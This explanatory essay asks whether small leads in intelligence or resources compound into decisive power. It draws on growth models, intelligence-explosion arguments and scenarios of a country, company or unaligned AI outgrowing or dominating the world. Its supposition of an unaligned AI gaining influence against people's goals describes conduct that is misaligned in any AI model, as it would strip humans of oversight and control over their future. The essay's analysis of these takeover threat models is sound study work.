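# Do small early advantages in intelligence or control compound into decisive power?

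## What it means for an advantage to compound

An advantage compounds when being ahead makes an actor grow faster than its rivals, so that its share of the total keeps rising. Compound interest alone doesn't do this, because two savers earning the same rate both get richer while their shares of the total stay the same. Economists have looked for compounding advantages in markets, biologists in populations, and political scientists in rivalries between states. Artificial intelligence (AI) has drawn new attention to the subject because AI systems may come to do the research that improves AI systems. Some writers expect a company or country that reaches that point a few months early to leave everyone else behind.

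An actor's power over others depends on its *share of control*, the fraction of all resources and decisions that it can direct. The actor may be a state, a company, an AI system or a coalition. If it starts slightly ahead of its rivals, should it expect its share to grow until none of them can resist it?

### Control and intelligence

Control is a stock of money, land, factories, computer chips and soldiers, and of authority, meaning the votes, offices and contracts that let one actor decide what others do. Intelligence is the ability to use that stock and to enlarge it. In *Machine intelligence and capital*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano counts resources as controlled by a set of values when they are used to serve those values, regardless of who legally owns them.

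Great intelligence can exist without much control. In *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for a reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace (2014) imagines an AI program whose copies are together far more capable than the rest of humanity. If many different parties direct those copies, the program does most of the world's work, but no single actor has gained power over the others. Grace thinks new technologies usually turn out this way. It is also common for someone to have control without great intelligence, such as a dull heir to a fortune.

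Intelligence and resources can each produce more of the other. An actor can use its intelligence to find investments, inventions and allies that add to its resources, then spend those resources on chips and researchers that raise its intelligence. Most arguments for compounding rest on this loop. Most objections are that one half of the loop is weak, or that rivals get much of the benefit.

### Growing in size and growing in share

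An actor can grow quickly and still lose share if the average growth rate, weighted by each actor's size, is higher than its own. Its share changes at a rate equal to the share times the difference between its growth rate and that average. *The law of proportionate growth and its siblings* (2019) calls this the Fisher-Eigen selection equation.

Suppose five actors start at equal size and grow at the paper's illustrative rates of 10, 12.5, 15, 17.5 and 20 percent a year. The average growth rate starts at 15 percent, so the actor growing at 17.5 percent gains share at first. But the fastest grower makes up more of the total each year, which eventually pulls the average above 17.5 percent. From then on, the second-fastest actor loses share, even though it still grows at 17.5 percent.

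Where the growth rates come from is the harder part. Much of the dispute fits into one rule:

growth rate = r × Y^e

Y is the actor's size, here its stock of control. The factor r measures how effectively the actor turns what it has into more, which depends on its intelligence and how much it saves. The exponent e sets how the growth rate responds to size. Doubling Y doubles the growth rate if e is 1, leaves it unchanged if e is 0, and cuts it by about 30 percent if e is −1/2.

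Biologists know the rule from work on the origin of life, where Y is the concentration of a self-copying molecule. *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (Karev and Koonin, 2013) lists the three outcomes under their established names: "survival of the common" when e is above zero, "survival of the fittest" when e is zero, and "survival of everybody" when e is below zero. Real molecules mostly fall in the last group, because new copies stick to the originals and stop them from copying again. A company that has used up its best projects, or has become too big to manage well, would be in a similar position.

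Suppose the follower starts at size 1 and the leader at 1.1, r is 3 percent a year for both, and they have no contact with each other.

| | e = 1 | e = 0 | e = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's size divided by follower's, at the start | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| The same after 20 years | 1.29 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| The same after 30 years | 11.0 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Leader's share of the two after 30 years | 92% | 52% | 52% |
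| Absolute gap after 30 years (0.10 at the start) | 100 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Follower's delay in reaching the leader's size, at all times | 3.0 years | 3.2 years | 3.3 years |

When e is 1, the leader's size becomes infinite a few months after year 30. *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* (2017) derives the same result for molecules and calls it "survival of the first". No real economy grows to infinite size, so the rule can hold only until energy, land or something else runs short.

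The divergence also comes late. In year 10 the ratio is still only 1.15, and an observer with ordinary economic data could hardly tell which column the two actors were in. With a weaker effect, such as e at 0.1, the ratio is only 1.11 even after 30 years. The sign of e determines where the process ends up if nothing interrupts it, but a small e could delay that outcome beyond the lifetime of everyone alive at the start.

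### A lead in size and a lead in effectiveness

Real rivals differ in r as well, and here a lead in intelligence behaves differently from a lead in control. When e is zero, starting size has no bearing on who wins in the end, and any lasting difference in r decides everything. *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems* (2018) recalls the old argument from ecology that a species with a doubling rate of 1.01 must eventually crowd out one with a doubling rate of 1. (The paper's own point is that this fails once growth stops being exponential.)

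The arithmetic is right, but the compounding is slow. The ratio between the two species doubles only once for every hundred doublings of the slower one. National economies have doubled about every 30 years, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. At that pace, a hundred doublings take 3,000 years, and few advantages in effectiveness last that long. If economies came to double every year, a hundred doublings would take a century.

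*The monetary growth order* (2012) shows, for both money and molecules, that when e is 1, the actor with the larger product of r and starting size wins. An actor with half the resources therefore wins if it is more than twice as effective. When e is below zero, no actor ends up with everything. Karev and Koonin show that the shares settle at levels that depend only on r, not on starting size. At e = −1/2, a 10 percent advantage in r eventually becomes a 21 percent advantage in size.

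So a small head start in resources compounds only if e is above zero. A small but permanent head start in intelligence eventually gives its holder the whole, even at e = 0.

Researchers have estimated e mostly for the world as a whole. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates have risen roughly in proportion to the size of the world's economy and population, which puts e near 1. Ben Garfinkel disputes that figure in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. David Roodman, who fitted a rule of this form to world output, replied there that the exact value of e matters less than whether it is above zero. In Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman describes any system whose growth rate rises with its size as "inherently unstable". Forethought treats recent national growth as roughly exponential, with e near zero.

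The long-run estimates do not apply to one country's growth relative to another's. People in one place could use ideas from another, and an idea that everyone can use raises everyone's growth rate. So e could be near 1 for the world even if no country grew faster than the others because it was large.

### What links the actors

In the table, each actor is independent of the others. Links between actors change what the rule should include, and people who agree about e may still disagree about those links.

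Trade changes Y because the growth of two countries that trade extensively depends on their joint size. Forethought therefore replaces "bigger countries grow faster" with "bigger trading blocs grow faster". Technology diffusion is the spread of a leader's knowledge to followers through publication, trade, imitation, hiring or theft. It raises a follower's r with less investment than the leader needed. Conflict moves the stock itself from one actor to another, so an actor that grows faster can still lose to one that is better at fighting.

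Even in the mild case, where e is below zero, competition for a common resource can prevent some actors from surviving. The formula predicts "survival of everybody" partly because, with a negative exponent, an actor's growth rate rises without limit as its size approaches zero, so nobody can die out. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, directly modelled how molecules stick together and found definite limits on how many kinds can coexist.

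They then added one kind whose free strands do not pair up, so it grows exponentially. It absorbed every increase in the total concentration while the concentrations of the other kinds stayed constant, and it could dominate even when it copied itself more slowly than they did. So rivals can have different values of e, and an actor that escapes the limits on everyone else's growth may be more dangerous than one that is only faster.

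### Ways of measuring a lead

A lead can be measured as a ratio, a share, an absolute gap or a length of time, and these measures don't always change together. In every column and year of the table, the follower reaches each size about three years after the leader. The lag stays constant for any two unconnected actors with the same r and e, because the follower grows as the leader did, only later. But the ratio rises sharply in one column and shrinks in another. Where e is −1/2, the ratio shrinks while the absolute gap grows, so one person can use the same numbers to report that the follower is catching up and another to report that it is falling behind.

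A delay matters more when growth is faster. A follower who is always one year behind trails by a factor of 1.03 when the leader grows 3 percent a year, and by a factor of 3 when the leader triples every year. In Grace's summary, Bostrom's historical examples show gaps of a few months to a few years between leading projects and the next. Such gaps have usually been tolerable. Bostrom worries that progress may accelerate so sharply that a project starting just behind is still far inferior when the first one reaches superintelligence, meaning intelligence well beyond the human level.

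The gap between the two largest AI powers, the United States and China, looks small or large depending on the measure. The top American model led its Chinese rival by 2.7 percent as of March 2026, according to the trade publication MeriTalk's report on the latest AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The same survey counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times the number in any other country. The model scores measure intelligence, and the data centers are part of the stock of control.

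### Ahead, pulling away, unstoppable

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the standard term for the most extreme kind of advantage. An actor has a *decisive strategic advantage* when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor could have this advantage without using it to form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single global decision-making agency.

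How large an advantage must be to give decisive power depends on the opposition. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may require a much greater advantage than threatening to destroy it. For example, a state with enough missiles to devastate every other state may still be unable to govern them.

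Most leads fall far short of this. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, distinguishes two lesser conditions. A *first-mover advantage* is an initial, time-limited lead in AI capability, deployment or infrastructure. In a *decisive economic advantage*, economic feedback widens the initial lead until no policy feasible for the follower can restore the balance in any period that matters strategically. Large outside shocks could still reverse a decisive economic advantage, and having one does not imply that the actor intends to dominate or has the military means to do so.

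These conditions do not have to occur in order. An actor with 95 percent of everything might be unstoppable even if its share stayed constant, and an actor whose lead is growing may reach some limit long before anyone has to obey it.

A small group that is ahead can still be very far from unstoppable. In a contribution to Grace's notes, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. One reader objected that a project need not outproduce the whole economy if it can overcome a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. The reader has a point that a project does not always need half of the world's output,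 but this helps a small team much less than it first seems to.

On whether a small lead becomes a decisive one, there are four main answers.

1. Leads compound: Forethought argues that if growth keeps speeding up with size after human-level AI, a country or bloc with a large enough start could outgrow everyone else, provided that it can stop its technology from spreading.
2. Shares of control stay roughly constant: Christiano expects that when machines do the work and owners reinvest what they have, the distribution of resources may freeze, and his "strategy-stealing assumption" adds that others can copy whatever strategy works for the leader.
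3. Leads erode: the economist Robin Hanson holds, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that innovation is mostly many small things, and, in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), that powerful technologies long kept secret within one project are rare.
4. It depends on which feedbacks are stronger: Sytsma finds that the same model of two competing economies produces convergence under some assumptions and extreme dominance under others.

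## The view that leads compound

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

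Good compared machines with people, but Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied his idea to rival projects. They argued that a project that is slightly ahead when the explosion begins may finish before the next one starts. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has made a similar argument about countries' economic growth. In both arguments, a small head start becomes a large one because growth speeds up with size (e is above zero).

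### Intelligence that produces intelligence

In her reading-group notes, Grace asked why anyone should expect an explosion from invested intelligence when invested money brings steady returns. Yudkowsky (2013) had offered an answer a year earlier in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Agriculture, science and computers all made people more productive, but people could not use those gains to get larger brains, faster neurons or better neural circuits, so the same kind of brain had to make every discovery. An AI system could use its gains to get more and faster hardware and better algorithms, and each improvement would help it find the next.

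Yudkowsky calls the size of this effect the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. A reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If k had reached 1.0006 without these delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

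The delay before a gain improves research matters as well as the size of the gain. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes both in a model of AI development. In the model, part of the potential gain from a better AI system is lost during development. The rest improves research only after a delay, and by then further improvements are harder to find. A laboratory that has to train and test each new system for six months therefore progresses more slowly than one that can improve a system it is already running, even if the gain is the same.

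Nobody knows how high an AI system's returns would be. If each step in performance takes exponentially more computing power, the gains shrink every round and the process stalls. If AI systems join a world economy that already has billions of people in it, no single system contributes much, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky expects much higher returns than this, partly because natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This is weak evidence about engineering, and he concedes that difficulty for natural selection and difficulty for engineers need not rise together.

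### The condition for acceleration

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. If AI systems do the research, progress can accelerate only if their capacity for research grows faster than the difficulty. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes this condition precise for the case where AI systems do all the research on AI software and the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Progress then accelerates if every doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles software capability, meaning that the same chips can do more than twice as much intellectual work.

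Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software has become efficient enough for the same chips to run two copies. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two copies write them in a month and a half. Under this rule, each doubling takes 75 percent as long as the one before, and output becomes infinite after eight months. But if the second doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. The four copies then need four and a half months for the next doubling, so research continues but keeps slowing down.

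Suppose a second company starts the same process one month after the first. In the accelerating case, the leader runs 128 copies by the end of month seven and the follower runs 16. Two weeks later, the leader runs 512 and the follower runs 32. In the slowing case, both companies run four copies at the end of month seven. The follower is one month behind in both cases, but the ratio of the leader's copies to the follower's keeps growing only if research accelerates.

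This condition can be written in terms of e, the exponent in the growth rule. Write R for the total research done so far, S for software capability, and s for the number of times S doubles when R doubles. Then S is proportional to R^s. The AI systems do research at a rate proportional to S, so the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(1 − 1/s), and e is 1 − 1/s. If s is 2, e is 1/2 and a lead compounds. If s is below 1, e is negative and the ratio between leader and follower shrinks.

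The research group Epoch estimated s for several kinds of software developed by human researchers. Its estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Forethought first put s for AI software at 1 to 4, to allow for new capabilities that measures of efficiency leave out. It then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2, because researchers made the past gains while their supply of computing power was growing quickly. That range includes values above and below 1, so we can't tell from these figures whether a software explosion would happen.

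The two ends of the range would differ greatly only after a while. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If s is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but capability still rises about 30-fold in the first year. If s is 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days and 8 days. So even if the process eventually fizzles out, a leader could pull far ahead for some months, provided its rivals have not yet started.

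Chips and training time could both slow the loop down. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run to test new ideas, and training a leading AI system can take months. Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments and training need. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a company could cut the length of its training runs to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for building more powerful systems. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it, though it regards both bottlenecks as open questions.

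More recent work finds that the condition does not hold yet. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply the elasticities along each feedback loop in AI development. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. If 1 percent better AI yields 0.5 percent more research, and 1 percent more research makes AI 1.2 percent better, the product is 0.6 and each round adds less than the one before. The paper's rough calculation suggests that the loops are still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but are getting stronger.

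They also point out that AI systems might improve at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving at the wider range of paid work. A company's AI systems could then improve explosively at one skill and give the company little control. Those who think leads compound are therefore making a forecast about AI systems that can do all of the research, and perhaps most other work as well. Today's data neither confirm that forecast nor rule it out.

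### The gap between projects and the length of the takeoff

Two projects that began an intelligence explosion on the same day and improved at the same pace would stay level, so an explosion doesn't by itself produce a single winner. Bostrom therefore compares the gap between the leading project and the next, which is months or years, with the length of the takeoff, the period between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the previous part of the reading-group notes, he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days.

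If the takeoff lasts days and the gap is months, the first project finishes before anyone else begins, but if the takeoff lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. A moderate takeoff could produce either outcome. In the two-company example, a one-month gap in an eight-month process became a ratio of 16. At a hundred times today's pace, a six-month gap would equal fifty years of progress at today's pace.

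The leader doesn't get this benefit from the start of the takeoff. Bostrom defines *crossover* as the point after which most of an AI system's further improvement comes from the system itself. Grace observes that before crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which is therefore probably improving about as fast as the system. A project's lead over its rivals at crossover should therefore matter more than whether it reached human-level AI first.

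Bostrom thinks the gap would also depend on how easily ideas spread, whether governments regulate the leader or take its gains, and whether a larger lead is easier to keep.

Yudkowsky had argued about much of this with Robin Hanson in a long exchange that began in late 2008 and was later published as a book. A large part of the dispute was about whether one project could take off alone. Yudkowsky argues that although knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the country with the most knowledge doesn't get further ahead every year because countries that are behind can easily import it. Early humans did pull further and further ahead of chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. An AI project would leave its rivals behind in the same way only if they could not obtain its improvements.

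He then describes the conditions that would favor a lone winner. There are only a few leading projects, they keep their research secret, and their systems differ so much that an improvement to one is useless to another. One project makes a basic improvement to its algorithms that pushes its returns above the threshold, and its system can spread over much more hardware while still acting as a single agent. Because growth is steepest near the end, a competitor seven days behind could then have far less advanced technology, and the leader could shut that competitor down or limit its growth.

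Yudkowsky thinks something close to this is more likely than a takeoff shared by the whole world, mainly because he expects very high returns. If returns are high enough, they outweigh the other conditions. His most extreme illustration, which he does not find plausible, is a simple trick that gives its discoverer superintelligence within five seconds. No rival would find the same trick in that time, and the discoverer would have no reason to sell it. He also gave some weight to the diversity of AI designs, but that point was stronger in 2013 than it is now that the leading companies mostly build similar large language models.

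A small project also has to overcome the disadvantage of its size, so Christiano thinks it would need an enormous jump in productivity. In Grace's notes, he describes one way a group could become large overnight. If AI research suddenly went from a small part of the economy to the most important part, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might hold 90 percent of the resources that now mattered. He considers this fairly unlikely, since it would happen only if the change surprised other investors.

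### Superexponential growth between countries

Davidson's argument starts with countries, which already have a large share of the world's resources. Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world considers what happens after artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do both intellectual and physical work. Today, an economy can use its output to buy more machines, but it can't quickly make more workers. After AGI, more output would also pay for more labor, which would produce more output. He expects this feedback loop, together with those that already exist, to make growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

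In his simplest version, countries neither trade nor learn from each other, and each country's growth rate is proportional to its output Y. This is the growth rule with e equal to 1, written as dY/dt = kY², where k is now a constant that is the same for every country. If a country starts with output Y0, the solution is

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

The denominator falls to zero when t reaches 1/(kY0), and output becomes infinite at that point, which is called a singularity. A country with a larger Y0 reaches its singularity sooner. If two countries start with 55 and 45 percent of their combined output, the larger one reaches its singularity in 82 percent of the time the smaller one takes.

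| Part of the time to the leader's singularity that has passed | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| 50% | 110 | 76 | 59% |
| 90% | 550 | 171 | 76% |
| 99% | 5,500 | 237 | 96% |
| 99.9% | 55,000 | 246 | 99.6% |

If the leader initially grows at 3 percent a year, its singularity is 33 years away. Its share rises from 55 to 59 percent in the first 17 years and reaches 76 percent by year 30, then 96 percent just three years later. The follower never gets poorer, and by the end its output is about five and a half times what it was at the start.

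How far ahead a real leader gets depends on how fast growth becomes before something stops it. Suppose the leader's economy is 50 percent larger than the follower's and both are growing at about 3 percent a year. The leader is then about 14 years ahead, and that lag stays constant. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large. Davidson's argument that one country could produce more than 99 percent of output therefore depends on output doubling every couple of years. He thinks the limits of technology would allow output to double within weeks.

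### Why the threshold is half of world output

The most obvious objection is that countries trade, so growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25 percent of the world's output. If it tried to grow without trading, the other countries could form a bloc with the remaining 75 percent and outgrow it. Once 90 percent of the time to that bloc's singularity had passed, the American share of world output would have fallen below 5 percent.

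Davidson accepts the objection and now claims that a country or bloc can outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output. Above that level, the leader would do so even if all trade stopped, so it could insist on trade terms that preserve its path to dominance. Below half, the rest of the world has the stronger bargaining position, because a country that refuses to trade will shrink to almost nothing as a share of world output.

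With the threshold at half of world output, a small lead means producing slightly more than the rest of the world combined, such as 51 percent to 49. No country is close to that today. Davidson suggests that leading in AI could take a country past half. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise relative to everyone else would put the United States at about 70 percent. China might also pass half this way if it led in AI.

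The comparison with Britain shows that a technological lead can greatly increase a country's share of world output. It is weaker evidence that a country's share can pass half. Britain's share took four centuries to rise from about 1 percent in 1500 to about 8 percent in 1900, which is still far below half. The United States would have to repeat Britain's relative gain from a much larger base, and before its rivals had AI of their own.

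A bloc could reach the threshold without any such rise. By Davidson's count, the United States and its allies already produce slightly more than half of world output. His figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia add up to about 50.5 percent, so the bloc would fall below half if Australia alone left.

### Cutting the rest of the world off

The next difficulty is that an economy needs many different goods, including roads, robots, solar panels and computer chips, and no country makes all of them by itself. Chip production is especially hard to move. An American chip industry without access to the Dutch company ASML would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows about making the machines that print circuits onto chips. A leader might therefore be unable to grow alone even if its economy were larger than all the others combined.

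Davidson replies that a leader with more than half of world output could keep its majority after stopping all trade. If everyone's output fell to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what remained and could still outgrow the others. It could also separate gradually, so that its output grew more slowly but never fell. Or it could use the threat of separation to obtain a trade agreement that leaves it on course to dominate.

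He thinks a leader might accept the loss because it would be temporary. When output doubles every year, or every week, an economy soon makes up for even a large loss.

The first part of this reply depends on both sides losing the same share of their output. If a leader with 55 percent loses two-thirds of its output and the others lose only half of theirs, the leader ends up with about 45 percent, and its rivals are on course to win. The actor that depends more on imports loses more, so a country with a narrow majority and few chip factories would take a serious risk by separating. Gradual separation reduces that risk by giving the leader time to replace its imports, but it also warns the others.

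Davidson's claim that the cost of separating would be "short-lived" is realistic only if the leader waits until growth is already very fast. Under the growth rule with e equal to 1, cutting output to a third also cuts the growth rate to a third. An economy that separates while growing at 3 percent a year therefore falls back to 1 percent and takes decades to recover. But if the leader waits, the rest of the world may have the same AI technology by then. Davidson considers the spread of technology the most serious objection to his argument.

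### From a temporary lead to a permanent one

Even a country that outgrew the rest of the world would not necessarily stay dominant. Technology has physical limits, and the leader would reach them first. Its growth would then slow while the followers kept growing. If they had been ten years behind, they would reach the same limits about ten years later, and the leader's enormous advantage in output would disappear. Each country's share of world output would then depend on how much land, energy and material it controlled.

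Davidson argues that a leader could prevent this by using its temporary advantage to take resources that nobody owns yet. The largest supply is in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest could raise its output about a billionfold if it did not run out of raw materials. Controlling the solar system might also give that country the best start in expanding beyond it.

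If the United States produced 90 percent of the world's output and claimed 90 percent of the solar system's energy, other countries could later match its technology and still have only the remaining tenth of the energy. Owning the energy would have turned a temporary lead in technology into a permanent advantage.

Expanding into space would not necessarily increase the leader's share. If each country claims space resources in proportion to its output, a country with 60 percent of output would get 60 percent of the energy. The leader would gain share only if moving first in space gave a strong advantage, and Davidson leaves open whether it would. The followers would also have a reason to resist if they saw this coming, although the leader might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty.

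A leader would have to claim and occupy these resources before the followers caught up. If building the rockets and solar collectors took 20 years, followers who were 10 years behind would arrive while much of the solar system was still unclaimed. Very rapid industrial growth makes the lead larger and shortens the time needed to make it permanent.

### Could a single company outgrow the world?

Davidson also asks whether a single AI company could outgrow everyone else. In this scenario, the company first automates its own research and gains a temporary monopoly on the most advanced AI. It protects the monopoly by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favorable regulation, or sabotaging its rivals. Since AI would by then do far more intellectual work than people, the company would control almost all of the world's intellectual labor.

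A company that leads in AI would still lack the factories, machines and power plants that turn ideas into goods. Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion. Even spending $1 trillion a year, the company could never buy more than half of this in time, so it would have to build machines that build more machines. Davidson assumes, generously, that it acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months before a rival catches up in AI. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion, which is more than the rest of the world has.

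The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months |
|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion |
| 2 months | about $23 trillion |
| 1 year | about $1.7 trillion |

Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI. At that speed the company ends up with less than half a percent of the world's capital. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the world's capital does not grow during the nine months, which is doubtful if the company sells AI services to other manufacturers.

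He later edited the essay to say that the scenario should have started later, after the software intelligence explosion, when the company's AI would be much more capable than the first AGI and might design machines that copy themselves much faster. This made the scenario more plausible to him than it had been at first. A company also has one advantage over a country. Its managers can refuse sales that would help competitors, whereas a government has to restrain many firms that each want to sell.

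Davidson still thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the world. It would need the monopoly, the self-copying machines and a government that left it alone, all within the same few months. The government would have strong reasons to step in, since the company could use that much industrial capacity to make weapons.

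## The view that shares of control stay roughly constant

In Davidson's model, the leader pulls ahead because its growth rate rises with its size. But if a dollar earns the same return in a large fortune as in a small one, e is zero, and actors who all reinvest everything keep their initial shares.

### Equal returns on capital

Christiano starts from his simplest model in his essay on machine intelligence and capital. The world uses this year's resources to make next year's, and whoever controls the inputs also controls the output. In that model, someone who received 1 percent of the world's resources today could expect to hold 1 percent for a very long time.

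Christiano admits that this model doesn't fit history, since the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on today's world. He thinks this is mainly because people have been the most important resource, and nobody can control the people of the next generation. A medieval lord could leave his land to his son, but he couldn't decide what his son would want or whom the peasants' grandchildren would work for.

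Machines are easier to own than human labor. If machine intelligence became so cheap that human wages fell below the cost of living, nearly all income would come from machines, land, natural resources and ideas. People who own these assets can usually keep what the assets produce, including more machines. So a model in which shares of control stay roughly constant might describe the future fairly well, even though it doesn't fit the past.

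A small lead would then stay small and last almost indefinitely. If one country held 26 percent of the world's resources and another held 25, neither could overpower the other just by reinvesting. Christiano finds this plausible but far from certain. He also thinks the arrival of machine intelligence could shift a great deal of influence, perhaps to machines with goals that people don't share. Shares would stop changing only after that, and by then they could be very unequal.

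This argument is weakest when applied to ideas. A better factory design costs the same to discover whether a company has one factory or ten, but it is worth ten times as much to the company with ten. A large owner that keeps its discoveries secret can therefore earn a higher return on research than a small one. Equal returns are more realistic if everyone can buy or copy the same designs.

### Patience and accuracy

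Real owners also spend some of what they earn, and those who spend a smaller fraction gain share. Suppose all capital earns 5 percent a year. One actor with 1 percent of the world's wealth reinvests everything, while everyone else spends a fifth of their income, so their wealth grows at 4 percent. The first actor will own half of the world's wealth after about 480 years. If capital doubled every year and everyone kept spending the same fraction of their income, it would take about 44 years.

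Christiano expects patient actors to end up with almost everything, after which shares become static again. They gain because they reinvest more of what they have, not because they are ahead. A small country that reinvests a larger fraction of its income than a large one will gain on it, so differences in patience can shrink a lead as easily as widen it.

Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved that complete markets also reward people for being right. In a complete market, people can buy, for every possible event, an asset that pays only if that event happens. If traders are equally patient and the economy's total output stays within fixed limits, wealth moves over time to the traders with the most accurate beliefs, and the others' shares shrink toward zero.

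Repeated bets on a fair coin show how fast this happens. One trader correctly believes that the chance of heads is 50 percent, and the other believes it is 60 percent. Each divides their wealth between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs. The ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's is multiplied by 5/6 when the coin lands heads and by 5/4 when it lands tails. One head and one tail together raise the ratio by about 4 percent, so it typically doubles every 34 tosses.

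If the second trader believed the chance was 51 percent, the doubling would take about 3,500 tosses, because an error one-tenth as large costs about one-hundredth as much. A slight advantage in judgment compounds in this market, but so slowly that other differences can easily hide it.

Patience is one such difference. In the first version of the bet, suppose the accurate trader spends 5 percent of its wealth between tosses and the other spends 3 percent. The trader with the wrong belief now comes out slightly ahead in the long run.

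Blume and Easley also showed that the result can fail when markets are incomplete. Traders with wrong beliefs can then survive and even drive out traders with correct ones. For example, people who are too optimistic about their investments may save more and so become richer. Real markets are far from complete. Nobody can buy shares in another country's secret weapons program, and governments rarely sell their authority. If output grows without limit, as it might after AGI, attitudes to risk also affect who survives. So the theorem gives a reason to expect that those with better judgment will gain wealth, but only a weak reason to expect that they will gain control in general.

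### Copying what works

A trader with poor judgment could also hire a better adviser. In 2019 Christiano made a much broader version of this point, which he called the *strategy-stealing assumption*. He imagines that people control 99 percent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with theirs, controls the other 1 percent. The people divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, each should expect to end up with as much as the AI, so people as a whole should expect to control 99 percent of the future.

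The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has a corresponding strategy that would gain them a similar amount of *flexible influence*. Flexible influence means resources and power that they can later use for almost any goal. People need this flexibility because they have not yet worked out what they want the distant future to look like.

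Making money is the easiest strategy to copy. An aligned AI, one that does what its owners want, can run the same business as an unaligned AI and give its owners the profits. Other strategies depend on how many partners each side has. If an unaligned AI gains by cooperating only with partners who share its goals, people can do the same as long as they have at least as many suitable partners. Christiano therefore thinks that a majority can copy a minority's strategies, but that the reverse isn't always true.

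The name comes from game theory. In gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then use it. An extra stone never hurts in gomoku, so both players would be certain to win, which is impossible. The argument doesn't require either player to watch an opponent and imitate its moves.

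### What the theorems guarantee

Christiano takes the idea of splitting into equal groups from Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each of n players chooses an action and receives a nonnegative share of a prize, and the shares add up to one. An unknown fact about the environment, x, may also affect the shares. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions swaps their shares. A coalition is a group of players who choose their actions together, possibly at random.

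Taylor proves that in any symmetric unit-sum game, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can earn an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k against any given policies of the other coalitions, whatever x is. The policy it needs may depend on what those other policies are.

The proof treats all the opponents as one group, which contains at most 1/k of the players. The large coalition can therefore form k − 1 groups of the same size, perhaps with some players left over. Each of these groups independently chooses its actions by the same random procedure as the opponents. Because the game is symmetric, all k groups have the same expected share, so the opponents' expected share is at most 1/k and the large coalition gets the rest.

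With 99 percent of the players, k is 100 and the coalition can expect at least 99 percent of the prize. The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities because k must be a whole number.

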